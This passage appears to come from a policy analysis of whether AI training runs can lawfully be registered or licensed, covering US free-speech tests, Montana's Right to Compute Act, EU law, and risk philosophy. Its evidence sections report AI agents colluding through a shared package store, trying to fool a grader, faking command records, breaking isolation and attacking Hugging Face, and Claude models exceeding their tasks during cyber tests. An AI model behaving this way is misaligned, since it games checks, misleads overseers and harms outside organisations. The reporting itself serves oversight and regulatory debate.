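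The analogy is imperfect because a confidential notice to an agency that a run will start next month informs no customer or investor. The emissions figures counted as commercial speech because investors could use them, and AB 2013 survived because customers could use the summaries. A developer could therefore argue that the notice is not commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applies by default. Confidentiality would not remove the First Amendment problem, since the Ninth Circuit blocked the reports on risks to children even though they were to go to the state's attorney general. But people routinely file factual returns with agencies about taxes, wages and imports, and courts have seldom seen these as a serious threat to free speech. Courts would most likely treat a notice that requires only figures the same way.

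### The likely test for each measure

The table gives the most likely test for each of four measures, assuming that Congress or a state legislature has passed a clear law that does not mention any opinion or subject.

| Measure | Likely test | What someone must show | What could change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny; possibly rational basis for a bare factual return | The government shows that the facts serve a substantial aim and that the duty is not excessive | Strict scrutiny if the developer must predict harm or adopt the state's view of a disputed question |
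| Licence to release a model | Intermediate scrutiny, as an administrative prior restraint | The government shows an important aim, little needless burden on speech, and fair procedures | Strict scrutiny if officials refuse because of what the model says |
| Licence to train | Rational basis if a court sees only the use of machines; otherwise intermediate scrutiny | Under rational basis, the developer must rule out every sensible reason; otherwise the government bears the burden, as with release | Strict scrutiny if approval depends on the model's values or expected answers |
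| Ban on publishing methods | Near-prohibition, as a classic prior restraint | The government shows that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | A somewhat easier test if the ban covers working code and leaves people free to explain the ideas |

A single law may contain several of these measures. Judges test each duty separately, but a weak duty can still endanger a sound one. In the climate case, the panel sent the emissions law back to the trial judge to decide whether the rest can stand without the part about suppliers and customers. WilmerHale warns that if it cannot, companies may no longer have to report even their own emissions. A legislature that added a legally doubtful duty to forecast risks to a simple register of training runs could likewise lose the register, unless the law clearly said that the register should stay in force without that duty.

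## Check for laws that set a higher standard

The tests that courts take from a constitution are a minimum. A legislature can require a stronger justification for some restrictions, so anyone designing a rule for training runs also has to check for such laws. Montana passed one for computing in 2025, and the European Union has had one for licences to provide services since 2006.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

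Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local restrictions on people's ability to privately own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to the wording of strict scrutiny, and "demonstrably" suggests that the government must provide evidence. Even if a licensing requirement for training would get only rational basis review or intermediate scrutiny under the federal Constitution, it could therefore face a much harder test in Montana.

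Supporters of Montana's higher standard wanted to stop judges from upholding laws on grounds the judges had thought up themselves. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* criticises this practice in cases about ordinary economic laws and praises Montana for ending it for laws on computing.

The Act covers far more than AI. Its definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, networks, sensors and analog tools. The protection also doesn't depend on scale, so a company planning a billion-dollar run gets the same protection as a student repeating a small experiment, although the student has the stronger liberty interest.

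Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) describes a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Courts applying strict scrutiny normally ask whether the aim is important enough and then, separately, whether the rule fits it. Montana's definition of a compelling interest includes part of the second question. Read literally, it means that even preventing mass deaths would not be a compelling interest if a less restrictive rule could prevent them.

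The definition gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- stopping nuisances that data centres cause

The list is open-ended. It doesn't mention biological attacks, but a court that accepted deepfakes as a compelling concern could hardly reject mass killing.

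The Act also creates one safety duty. Anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. A plan prepared under federal rules also meets this duty. The duty falls on the user of the system, not on the company that trained it, and the policy is due only after the system is in use. The duty applies only if the AI makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. There is no penalty for ignoring it. *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) criticised both the vague rules and the lack of penalties.

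Some supporters describe Montana's law as stricter than it is. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) lists a compulsory shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements, and Lee and Castro write in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that human operators must be able to take control in an emergency. An earlier title of the bill mentioned shutdown capabilities, but legislators struck those words, and the final text has no such requirement.

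### A register and a licence under the Act

Suppose a Montana agency required a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The Act counts permits, tests and conditions as government actions, but only if they restrict "the common or intended use" of the equipment. A licence requirement clearly does, because a company that bought chips to train models could not use them for such a run until it had the licence. The agency would have to show that the licence was necessary and that nothing milder would work. It would also struggle to show that a licence in Montana alone protected anyone, because the company could rent chips across the border in Wyoming. A national government has this problem to a lesser degree.

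A register is harder to classify. If a developer can file a form and start training the same day, it can use its chips as it intended, and the agency can argue that the Act does not apply. The developer can reply that "condition" is on the list, and that filing is a condition of training if training without filing is illegal. The agency has the better argument as long as the form is short and nobody has to wait. Its argument weakens if registration brings expensive duties. A developer that must pay for an audit before it starts training cannot use its chips until the audit is done, much as if it were waiting for a licence.

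Two phrases in the Act could limit its effect. The first is "for lawful purposes". An official might argue that training without a licence is unlawful, so the Act doesn't protect it. A court would probably reject that reading, because under it no ban could ever violate the Act.

The second phrase, which describes the restrictions the Act covers as infringing "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", is more troublesome. It could mean that every restriction on computing infringes those rights, or that the Act covers only the restrictions that do. On the narrower reading, a developer would first have to show that its training run involved one of the two rights, and would again have to argue about whether training is expression. The broader reading has support in the legislature's finding that the state constitution's rights to property and expression "embody" a right to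 own and use computational tools.

### Later state laws and federal law

Montana's Act limits agencies, cities and counties, but it hardly limits the legislature that passed it. Montana Code Annotated's *All statutes subject to repeal* (2009) lets legislators repeal any statute at any time unless the statute itself provides otherwise. They might also override the Act without repealing it, by passing a later law that conflicts with it. In a legal opinion, the Montana Department of Justice (2005) quoted the rule that when two laws are irreconcilable "the latest prevails", because otherwise one legislature could control the next.

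If Montana's legislators passed a clear licensing law for training runs in 2027, it would override the Act wherever the two conflicted, even if nobody had produced any evidence for it. Appleseed AI therefore overstates the Act's effect when it says that the Act makes the legislature justify its restrictions. The Act might still lead a court to read an unclear licensing law narrowly. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to compute explained*, more carefully say that a right-to-compute law gives courts, agencies and future lawmakers a baseline.

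The findings could matter more than the operative text. If Montana's highest court agreed that the state constitution protects computing, the constitution would bind the legislature too. But the court could disagree, because legislators can't settle what a constitution means by passing an ordinary law.

By its own terms, the Act does not affect federal law. If Congress required a licence for large training runs, developers in Montana would need one. Congress could also block state regulation. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Such a law could stop a state from restricting training however good its reasons were, whereas a right-to-compute law lets a state agency restrict training if its reasons are good enough.

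### Similar bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state legislators, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* with nearly the same text as Montana's law but without the duty on critical infrastructure. By late April 2026, the Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC), which defends the powers of local governments, was tracking five right-to-compute proposals in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia (LSSC, *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, 2026). Montana appeared to be the only state with such a law in late 2026.

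New Hampshire considered the strongest version, a constitutional amendment under which the right of individuals to use computation resources "shall not be infringed" (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *CACR6 (2025) Detail*, 2025). It would have bound the legislature as well as the agencies, and Lee and Castro point out that it specified no exceptions. Taken literally, it would have protected a training run intended to design a weapon, so courts would have had to create exceptions. The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026).

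A New Hampshire bill for an ordinary statute did better at first. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) shows that a House committee backed it 15 to 0 and the House passed it in March. The Senate sent it for further study in May. Cornerstone Action's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) lists 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour, though people who write to a committee are not a representative sample of the public.

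The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is clearer than Montana's law about whom it binds. It applies to state agencies and local governments and expressly excludes the General Assembly. It also protects the "development" of computational resources and mentions permit requirements, so if an agency created a training licence on its own, the licence would almost certainly have to meet the higher standard. A committee has approved the bill, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*.

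Idaho's bill addressed training most directly. Lee and Castro report that it would have barred the state and its cities and counties from passing or applying laws that interfered with developing, training or using AI. The bill failed in committee, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*.

Supporters of these laws start from a presumption of liberty. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says the bill "flips that burden onto the government". Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and a startup that can't release its software until officials clear it. They worry that a threshold aimed at the largest developers would set a precedent for lower thresholds.

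The home server is a poor example, because chip time for a run at the European threshold costs about $14 million. The worry about lower thresholds is more serious, because some international proposals would already affect universities. Barkley and Chinault want governments to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. That would be enough only if officials could still act in time after the conduct began.

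LSSC objects that most of the bills would hold local governments to a very high standard whenever they restrict AI. Gizmodo reports a related criticism, that large corporations may benefit most because states and cities would find it harder to regulate AI projects. The bills' wording gives this some support, since a few companies own most of the largest data centres, though Montana does let governments act against nuisances that the buildings cause. The Mackinac Center reports that the testimony against Ohio's bill was about how much water data centres use. There seems to have been little debate there about whether a dangerous training run should need permission.

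The label "right" is open to criticism too. People value a right to free speech because they can use it against the legislature, even when they say something unpopular. Montana's Act gives them little protection against the legislature, and its examples of compelling interests are mostly things voters would be glad to see regulated. New Hampshire's amendment would have created a right in the fuller sense, but legislators rejected it.

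### Article 9 of the Services Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), known as the Services Directive, is about a type of rule, whatever the business. Article 9 limits what the Directive calls authorisation schemes, under which a business needs an official decision before it may provide a service. A member state may keep such a scheme only if it meets three conditions:

- The scheme does not discriminate against the provider.
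- An overriding reason of public interest justifies the need for it.
- No less restrictive measure would achieve the aim, in particular because an inspection after the business had started would come "too late to be genuinely effective".

Public security and public health count as overriding reasons, so a government that wanted to prevent AI-assisted attacks would easily have a good enough aim. It would find it harder to show that milder measures would not work. It would have to explain why it could not let developers start training and inspect them later.

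Under the Directive, a register counts as an authorisation scheme, whatever it is called, if a business has to wait for officials to acknowledge its declaration before it can lawfully begin. Article 9 therefore applies if a developer must wait for a confirmation email before training, but not if it may start as soon as it files a notice.

### How courts have applied the Directive

*Cali Apartments* (2020) is the closest precedent for choosing between a register and a licence. Paris required owners to get permission before repeatedly letting furnished homes to tourists for short stays. A company and a private owner who had let flats without permission challenged the rule. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that a shortage of rental housing was an overriding reason for it. The Court also considered a milder scheme, in which owners would declare their lettings and face penalties for breaking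 the rules. It allowed the licence because the milder scheme would have let officials act only afterwards, too late to stop homes from being rapidly converted into tourist lets. A government could use the same reasoning to license training, but much of its case would rest on predictions, whereas Paris had evidence of homes already occupied by tourists.

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Legal Services Board* (2015), decided while Britain was in the EU, shows how much evidence a regulator might need. Regulators wanted judges to assess barristers and other advocates who handled serious criminal trials. The barristers' regulator had suggested a milder scheme in which advocates would choose their own level of work and stay there unless judges raised concerns. The board that approved the stricter scheme admitted that its evidence of poor advocacy was limited, but said that conclusive evidence would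 be very hard to find without a scheme. The Court dismissed the barristers' appeal. It held that the scheme would satisfy Article 9 if the Directive applied, so it did not need to decide whether the Directive applied.

AI regulators have the same difficulty, because companies hold most of the evidence. But the advocates' scheme was less restrictive than a licence to train an AI model would be. Advocates could register, get provisional accreditation and appear in court while judges assessed their work. A comparable AI scheme would let a developer begin its training run while inspectors examined the model at set points.

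European courts have also allowed states to act on uncertain risks. In *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes* (2009), the Court of Justice upheld a German rule that only pharmacists may own pharmacies. It said that when a risk to human health is uncertain, a state need not wait until the danger is fully apparent. The state still has to explain why its measure suits the danger.

The *Hemming* litigation was about a related rule in Article 13 of the Directive, which limits licence fees to the cost of the authorisation procedure. Timothy Hemming and other owners of sex shops in Soho did not dispute that they needed licences, but they objected to the fees. For 2011–12, Westminster City Council charged each applicant £29,102, of which £2,667 was for processing the application. The other £26,435 paid for running and enforcing the licensing system, and the council would refund it if it refused the licence.

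In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that the council could make licence holders pay for enforcement, including action against unlicensed shops. It asked the Court of Justice whether the council could collect that money with the application. In 2016 the Court of Justice said the council could not, even if it promised to refund unsuccessful applicants.

*Hemming* therefore shows how closely courts examine the details of a scheme once both sides accept that a licence is needed, not when a licence is necessary. Suppose an AI office spent €200,000 assessing each application and several million euros a year looking for secret training runs. Under the *Hemming* rulings, it could charge all applicants for the assessment when they applied, but it could ask only those who received a licence to help pay for the search.

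### The limits of Article 9

Article 9 binds member states, not the EU legislature. Any other EU law that regulates access to a particular service overrides the Directive where the two conflict. If the EU created a licence to train, developers could not use Article 9 to defeat it.

They could still invoke proportionality, a general principle of EU law. As the UK Supreme Court explains, EU courts ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim and whether a less burdensome one would achieve it. Sometimes they also ask whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. How strictly they apply these tests depends on the case. In *Fedesa* (1990), drug makers and others challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, partly because they thought science had shown the hormones to be safe. The Court of Justice upheld the ban and said it would strike down such a policy choice only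 if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". The same licensing requirement for training could therefore face a stricter test if France adopted it than if the EU did.

Other EU laws might rule out a national licence before a court considered Article 9 of the Services Directive. The first recital of the AI Act, part of its introductory explanation, says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also forbids member states to require prior authorisation specifically for online services, and under the Services Directive, Article 9 cannot justify a scheme that the E-Commerce Directive prohibits. If selling access to a model over the internet is an online service, a national licence specifically for such sales could be unlawful, however strong the evidence for requiring one.

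It is also uncertain whether training a model counts as providing a service. The Directive covers economic activities that someone normally pays for, and customers pay for access to a finished model. A government could argue that it is regulating the use of machines rather than a service. A developer would answer that it must train a model before it can sell access, so a licence to train controls entry to the business. No court has tested either argument. Article 9 would apply more clearly to a licence to release a model for sale, but it probably wouldn't help a publicly funded laboratory that sold nothing.

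### The EU Charter and the AI Act's research exemption

The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Two of its freedoms matter for AI training. Article 13 says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, but only "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices".

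Article 52 applies the same general test to limits on both, so the words "free of constraint" don't rule out limits. A law must provide for the limit, and the limit must respect the essence of the freedom, be proportionate and necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect other people's rights.

The Court of Justice has been lenient about limits on business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), EU law required a broadcaster with exclusive rights to show football matches in Austria to let other channels use short extracts for little or no money. The Court upheld the rule and said governments may interfere with business in many ways for the public interest. It gave academic freedom more protection in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), which concerned conditions that drove the Central European University's main teaching out of Budapest. The Court found that Hungary had violated both Article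 13 and Article 16. A university refused a licence to train would therefore have a more promising claim than a company that wanted to sell a chatbot, though neither case was about access to dangerous technology.

The AI Act protects research more directly. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory that trained a huge model to study how learning works, and never offered it to anyone else, could rely on the first exemption. If it published the weights for anyone to use, including companies, it probably could not, because research would no longer be the only purpose.

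The second exemption is hard to reconcile with the Act's duty to notify the Commission about large models, because notice can be due before training ends. A developer might argue that a run still in progress is exempt development. The Commission could reply that the notice concerns the planned release and would be of little use if it always arrived after training.

Neither exemption depends on compute, so a scientific run of 10²⁷ operations can qualify as easily as one of 10²⁰, although thieves might be far more interested in the larger model. If a legislature wanted to license dangerous runs at the training stage, copying these exemptions would exempt many of the runs it wanted to control. It could instead exempt small scientific runs and give larger ones a quick licensing decision.

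### Protecting an activity and limiting a type of rule

Montana's Act protects the use of computers against many kinds of restriction. Article 9 covers many businesses, but it limits only schemes that require them to obtain an official decision. If a Montana agency banned every training run above 10²⁷ operations, it would have to meet the Act's full standard. If an EU member state imposed the same ban, Article 9 would not apply, because developers would have no decision to ask for. They would have to rely on the EU treaties' general rules on free movement, which also require proportionality.

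A student who trains a model at home for fun could rely on the Act in Montana, but not on Article 9 in Europe, because she provides no service. A company that objected to an expensive audit might also have a stronger case in Montana, because Article 9 would help it only if officials had to approve the audit before the company could go ahead.

Montana's approach suits someone who thinks computing is as important as speech. Under Article 9, though, a government that licenses architects or hairdressers has to explain why it cannot inspect them later instead, so a developer can demand the same explanation without showing that training a model is a special liberty.

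## Show a harm serious and likely enough to justify restriction

Whichever test applies, the government has to name a harm that its rule would prevent. Preventing harm to others is the least disputed reason for restricting anyone, but most training runs hurt nobody. The worry is that a run will produce a model that someone later uses in an attack, or that acts against its developer's wishes. A government that wants to register or license training therefore has to justify its rule by the risk of harm, and explain how likely a harm must be before the state may act.

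### Feinberg's rules for risky conduct

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg gave legislators rules for conduct that might cause harm but often doesn't. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a ban, and vice versa. Legislators then compare the risk with the value of the conduct to the person who does it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver may run a red light but a teenager racing for fun may not, even if they are equally likely to hit someone. For extremely valuable conduct, Feinberg would accept risks up to the point of a clear and present danger.

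These rules help supporters of a licence, because a harm as grave as mass killing could justify restrictions even at a low probability. They also help developers, who can say that advanced models are extremely valuable. But only the value that a restriction would take away counts. If a licence delays a run by two months, people lose two months of that model's benefits, not all of AI's future benefits to medicine. A register takes away almost nothing, so even a small risk could outweigh the loss.

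Feinberg's rules specify whether each consideration counts for or against restriction, but not how much weight to give it. Two legislators could therefore follow the rules and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster justifies a licence.

### Nozick on compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw risk as a problem for theories of strong individual rights. If even a tiny chance of injuring someone violates that person's right not to be injured, nobody may drive a car. Otherwise, the violation must begin at some higher probability, and Nozick could not see a principled way for a theory of natural rights to set it.

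He argued that people may sometimes forbid a risky activity as long as they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is a man with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Driving is a normal and important part of life, and this man might never have hurt anyone, so the people made safer by the ban should make up his disadvantage, for instance by paying what taxis cost him beyond the price of running a car. They don't owe him everything he would have gained by driving, and they would owe nothing to someone they forbade to play Russian roulette on other people.

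A company that can't start a billion-dollar run has a weak claim to compensation under this principle, because training huge models is not a normal part of most people's lives and the company can still sell the models it has. A university laboratory has a better claim if officials refuse it a licence for a project that would probably have been harmless. The state could offer it time on a public supercomputer for a smaller run, or let its researchers study a model that another developer has trained. Having to compensate people would also give officials a reason not to refuse licences lightly, though if the scheme were generous, some people might apply for runs they never meant to carry out.

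### A break-even calculation

Economists would put numbers on Feinberg's comparison. Let C be what a rule costs each year, H the harm it guards against, and Δp the amount by which it cuts the yearly chance of that harm. The rule pays for itself if

Δp × H > C

Suppose a licensing scheme costs $2 billion a year and guards against a harm of $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use, that is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The scheme breaks even when

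Δp = $2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002

So the licence has to cut the yearly chance of the disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, a licence that prevents a quarter of such disasters cuts it by 0.25 points and passes, while one that prevents only a tenth cuts it by 0.1 points and fails. Someone can therefore agree that the danger is real and still reject the licence because it wouldn't reduce the danger enough.

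The answer moves a long way with the inputs:

| Scheme | Yearly cost | Harm | Cut in yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The licence above | $2 billion | $1 trillion | 0.2 points |
| The same licence, smaller harm | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2 points |
| The same licence, which also delays $8 billion of benefits | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| The original licence, with its cost counted double to protect a special liberty | $4 billion | $1 trillion | 0.4 points |
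| A simple register | $20 million | $1 trillion | 0.002 points |

Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, so these inputs are judgements. Suppose a legislator thinks the licence has an 80 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 20 per cent chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.2 points, which is the break-even figure. If she thought success slightly more likely, she would vote for the licence while still believing it would probably achieve nothing. That would be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to insure a house that will probably never burn down, but her case would depend entirely on a guess about the less likely outcome.

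It is also easy to assume a larger harm. If the harm were $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output, the licence would have to cut its yearly chance by only 0.002 percentage points to be worth the cost. No evidence could confirm or refute an effect that small, so the calculation could be used to justify almost any rule.

Even if we knew every cost and benefit exactly, an expected-value calculation would not settle a claim about rights. Suppose that closing a newspaper would cost its owners and readers $2 billion and save everyone else $3 billion by preventing financial panics. Closing it would produce a net gain of $1 billion, but a gain to the majority does not override a right in Dworkin's strong sense.

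People who live with a risk can make the same objection. If a training run would earn a company $3 billion while imposing an expected loss of $2 billion on strangers, it has an expected net gain of $1 billion. The strangers can still say that they never agreed to the risk and that the company has no right to gamble with their lives. Adding up gains and losses hides who gets which, and that matters to both sides of the licensing debate.

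### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can act on a computer, for example by running commands. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

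OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found they could leave notes for each other in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

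About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could see.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, gained administrator-level control over one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

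A real attack on a company is better evidence than a forecast. This one shows that a leading developer can lose control of its agents for days without noticing. It doesn't show that the agents would kill anyone, and the damage was far below the fifty deaths or billion dollars that the July version of the FRONTIER Act uses to define a catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues were not free to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had no access to the main model, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and had to let OpenAI redact their findings.

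For these reasons, some online commenters refused to call *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* independent. They are right that a regulator should want better access. But OpenAI had little reason to make itself look worse than it was, so the restrictions are more likely to have hidden damaging facts than to have produced false damaging findings.

The attack happened during internal testing, but OpenAI traces it back to training. On 8 May, an agent in a training run couldn't reach files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to break through the package store to the internet and failed. On 12 May, an agent in another run left a note asking whether others had a file it needed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in the store. In reinforcement learning, models practise on working software, so they can cause damage before their training is finished.

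The model behind most of the July attack had trained while this message board was in use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

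Anthropic's experience suggests that danger during training depends heavily on how well a company isolates its agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, when an error connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring about training but not conclusive, because an earlier search had missed one of the four cases, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the new search had flagged.

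Problems were more frequent in tests by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. As in the four earlier cases, the danger arose during testing rather than training.

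### The British hacking tests

AISI also tests how well models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no way in left on purpose.

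In December, AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits of its tests: the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. The tests therefore show what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards or stole the weights, but not that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a company.

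AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it, so the result is evidence about a finished model and what could happen if people misused it inside the company or after release. The model attacked the network because the testers told it to, which is not evidence of how it behaved during training.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. Anyone who predicted GPT-6 Astra's performance on this range from the older model's would have badly underestimated it. This indirectly supports acting before the next training run, because a developer can't rely on the last model to show that the next one will be safe. It also weakens the case for a licence to train, because officials would have to decide with the same poor evidence.

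OpenAI's classification of both Astra models supports the claim that the danger is serious. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to Constantin, OpenAI believes both Astra models meet this definition, and AISI's results support that view.

The danger after release is greatest when a developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most capable models at hacking, and later tests showed smaller gaps. AISI warns that the gap may widen, because those tests came before the latest jumps in ability.

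### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The third body of evidence concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. In its August 2026 assessment of its models' risks, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed that rating in October, using only the internal version of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling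 out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access to Anthropic's data and covered the risks of AI that does AI research. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

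The October review supports concern about future models more than alarm about current ones. Opponents of licensing can fairly say that outside reviewers found the present risk low, but supporters can answer that the next training run is meant to remove the weakness that kept it low.

These reviews mostly cover what models might do once a company is using them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. This supports a rule that applies at first internal use. It supports a rule on training only if officials could not act in time between the end of a run and that first use.

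### What the evidence would prove in court

A registration or licensing requirement would probably have survived rational basis review even before the attack on Hugging Face, so the government would hardly need this evidence under that standard.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder to pass. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state had studies showing at most a correlation between the games and aggression, and the Court wanted proof of an actual problem. The attack on Hugging Face is such a problem, and a court would probably accept that preventing powerful cyberattacks is a compelling aim.

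The government would then have to show that the evidence supports its rule. The events of May to July strongly support a duty to isolate and monitor agents while they train. They give less support to a licence for every run above 10²⁶ operations, including runs in which the model never operates a computer. None of this evidence is about biological weapons, so a licence justified by that danger would need separate proof.

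If a court required direct and immediate danger, as it might for a ban on publishing research, the evidence would not be enough, because nobody can show that a planned run will surely cause a disaster. An official who had known on 11 July what the agents were doing could have met that standard for an order to stop them, because they were already attacking someone. But even OpenAI did not know, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Requiring immediate danger can therefore prevent the state from acting until the damage has begun.

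### The state's burden and the applicant's burden

People who argue about the burden of proof in AI often confuse whether the government must justify a licensing scheme with whether a company applying for a licence must show that its project is safe. Both burdens can apply, as they do with medicines. A legislature needs good reasons to require approval for new drugs, but once it requires approval, each manufacturer must prove that its own drug works and is safe enough to sell.

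Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI developers should bear the applicant's burden. They think regulators have relied too much on remedies after the event, which often come too late for vulnerable people or never come. Under their scheme, a developer of high-risk AI would have to show before deployment that its system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and open to correction. Developers are also well placed to supply this evidence, because they built the system and hold the records.

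Their argument is about deployment, when an applicant can measure how often its system makes mistakes or treats groups differently. Before training there is no system to measure, so extending the scheme to training requires a further argument.

In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes tiered licences, from simple notification for weak systems to quantitative guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops the most powerful ones. He would act before development because an owner who has spent a fortune on a model will want to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. He would also cap the compute behind any model's output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP.

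Critics reply that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. If officials strictly applied a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, they would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a ban. If they applied it loosely, developers might have to produce thousands of pages that satisfied officials without making anyone safer, which would suit large companies with compliance departments.

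Anthropic's own assessment gives some support to this objection. Its argument about misalignment depends on eight main claims, several of which are hedged with "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". It is probably among the most detailed safety arguments any developer has published, but METR still found it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so an office that required certainty would have to reject it.

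But a licence doesn't have to require certainty. American nuclear regulators ask for "reasonable assurance" that a plant will adequately protect the public. An AI office could likewise ask whether agents can reach the internet during training, who monitors them, and how quickly staff can stop a run. Developers can answer those questions with evidence before training starts, even if they can't prove anything about the finished model's aims.

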